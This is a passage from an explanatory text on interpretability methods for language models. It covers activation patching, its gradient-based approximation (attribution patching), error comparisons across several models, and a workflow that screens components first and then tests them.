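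In denoising, restoring one activation also restores the effects of earlier components on it, a complication that also affects activation maps. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring back "Prize", but only because that activation already includes the information from both words that the head brought together.

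Patching can also put a network into an unusual state, much as a black rectangle makes an image unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score language models' answers, warns that this is a particular problem when researchers set activations to zero. Using activations from a similar prompt is usually safer, although they may still not fit the prompt they are patched into.

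Redundancy is a problem here too. In one task, a model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Noising would then show only about 30% of what the original heads contributed, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model hardly uses them.

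Patching several components at once can reveal backup components, but *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that there are too many combinations for a full search to be practical. Denoising finds redundant components faster, but the paper reports that the resulting set reproduces the model's behaviour less faithfully.

To test a whole set, researchers can add noise to everything outside it and check whether the model still gives the answer. This is like showing an image classifier only the dog's face. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking that restoring the set restores the behaviour, that disabling it destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold for new examples.

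### Estimating the result with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces these runs with a gradient estimate. Write a for a component's current activation, a′ for the one from the other prompt, and M for the target score as a function of that activation. The real effect of the patch and its estimate are

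- activation patching: M(a′) − M(a)
- attribution patching: (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

The estimate multiplies the slope by the size of the change, as gradient times input does for an image with a zero baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

Kramár and colleagues took the gradient on the clean prompt, which estimates the effect of noising. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would be zero for a component with a complete backup. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt estimates the effect of denoising instead, and would be better at finding redundant components.

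The estimates also miss components that have a real effect. One of the two main causes Kramár and colleagues identify is saturation, as in the function that levels off at 1. An attention head may already give nearly all its attention to one word. A tiny change then makes almost no difference, but swapping in the activation from the other prompt would redirect that attention. To fix this, they recalculate the attention exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

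The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient slightly overestimates the size of the indirect effect, giving −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. To prevent this, the researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. When they block the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the estimate is +10. This method takes one backward pass per layer.

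### How closely do the estimates agree with real patching?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. "Names" is the task with John and Mary, and "facts" is a test of factual knowledge. The last two columns use a one-step and a five-step correction for how the slope changes.

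| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but one step makes the Pythia result much worse because the activation changes so much. For facts, the errors remain large even after five steps, so these estimates are a poor substitute for real patching.

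Rankings matter more than exact values when researchers only want to choose components to test. Zhang and Wang found Kendall's rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the methods put about 68% to 86% of component pairs in the same order. This is useful for screening, but an important component can still rank far too low. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked only 27th by attribution patching.

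Integrated Gradients can also improve the estimates, but Zhang and Wang calculate that applying it to each head separately would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours.

### Screening first, then testing

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank the components and then patching the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This removes false positives, because patching reveals when a component with a high estimate has no real effect. But it still misses components that matter if their estimates were too low for them to be patched.

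They propose checking for such omissions by patching random groups of the remaining components and comparing the average effect of groups that include a given component with that of groups that don't. This puts an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the size of any effect the screening missed. The calculation assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between them can make the limit unreliable.

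Zhang and Wang instead flag components whose estimates look unreliable because the slope is changing quickly. In a test on Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. The method flagged the GPT-2 head that ranked 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

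This method can still fail when the output has completely levelled off. In the saturated example, both the slope and its rate of change are zero at x = 2. Zhang and Wang's rule flags any component with an estimate of zero, but the one-step correction adds zero to that estimate. The researcher has to actually patch the component or take several steps towards the other activation.

The same workflow suits images. An auditor can run the model on only the top regions from a map and treat a low score as a sign that the map is missing something. In the invented X-ray, Grad-CAM would have ranked the lungs first, and the auditor would have looked elsewhere after seeing that the lungs alone scored 0.41. If the score is high, the auditor can run the model again with those regions hidden to see whether the rest of the image is also enough for a high score.
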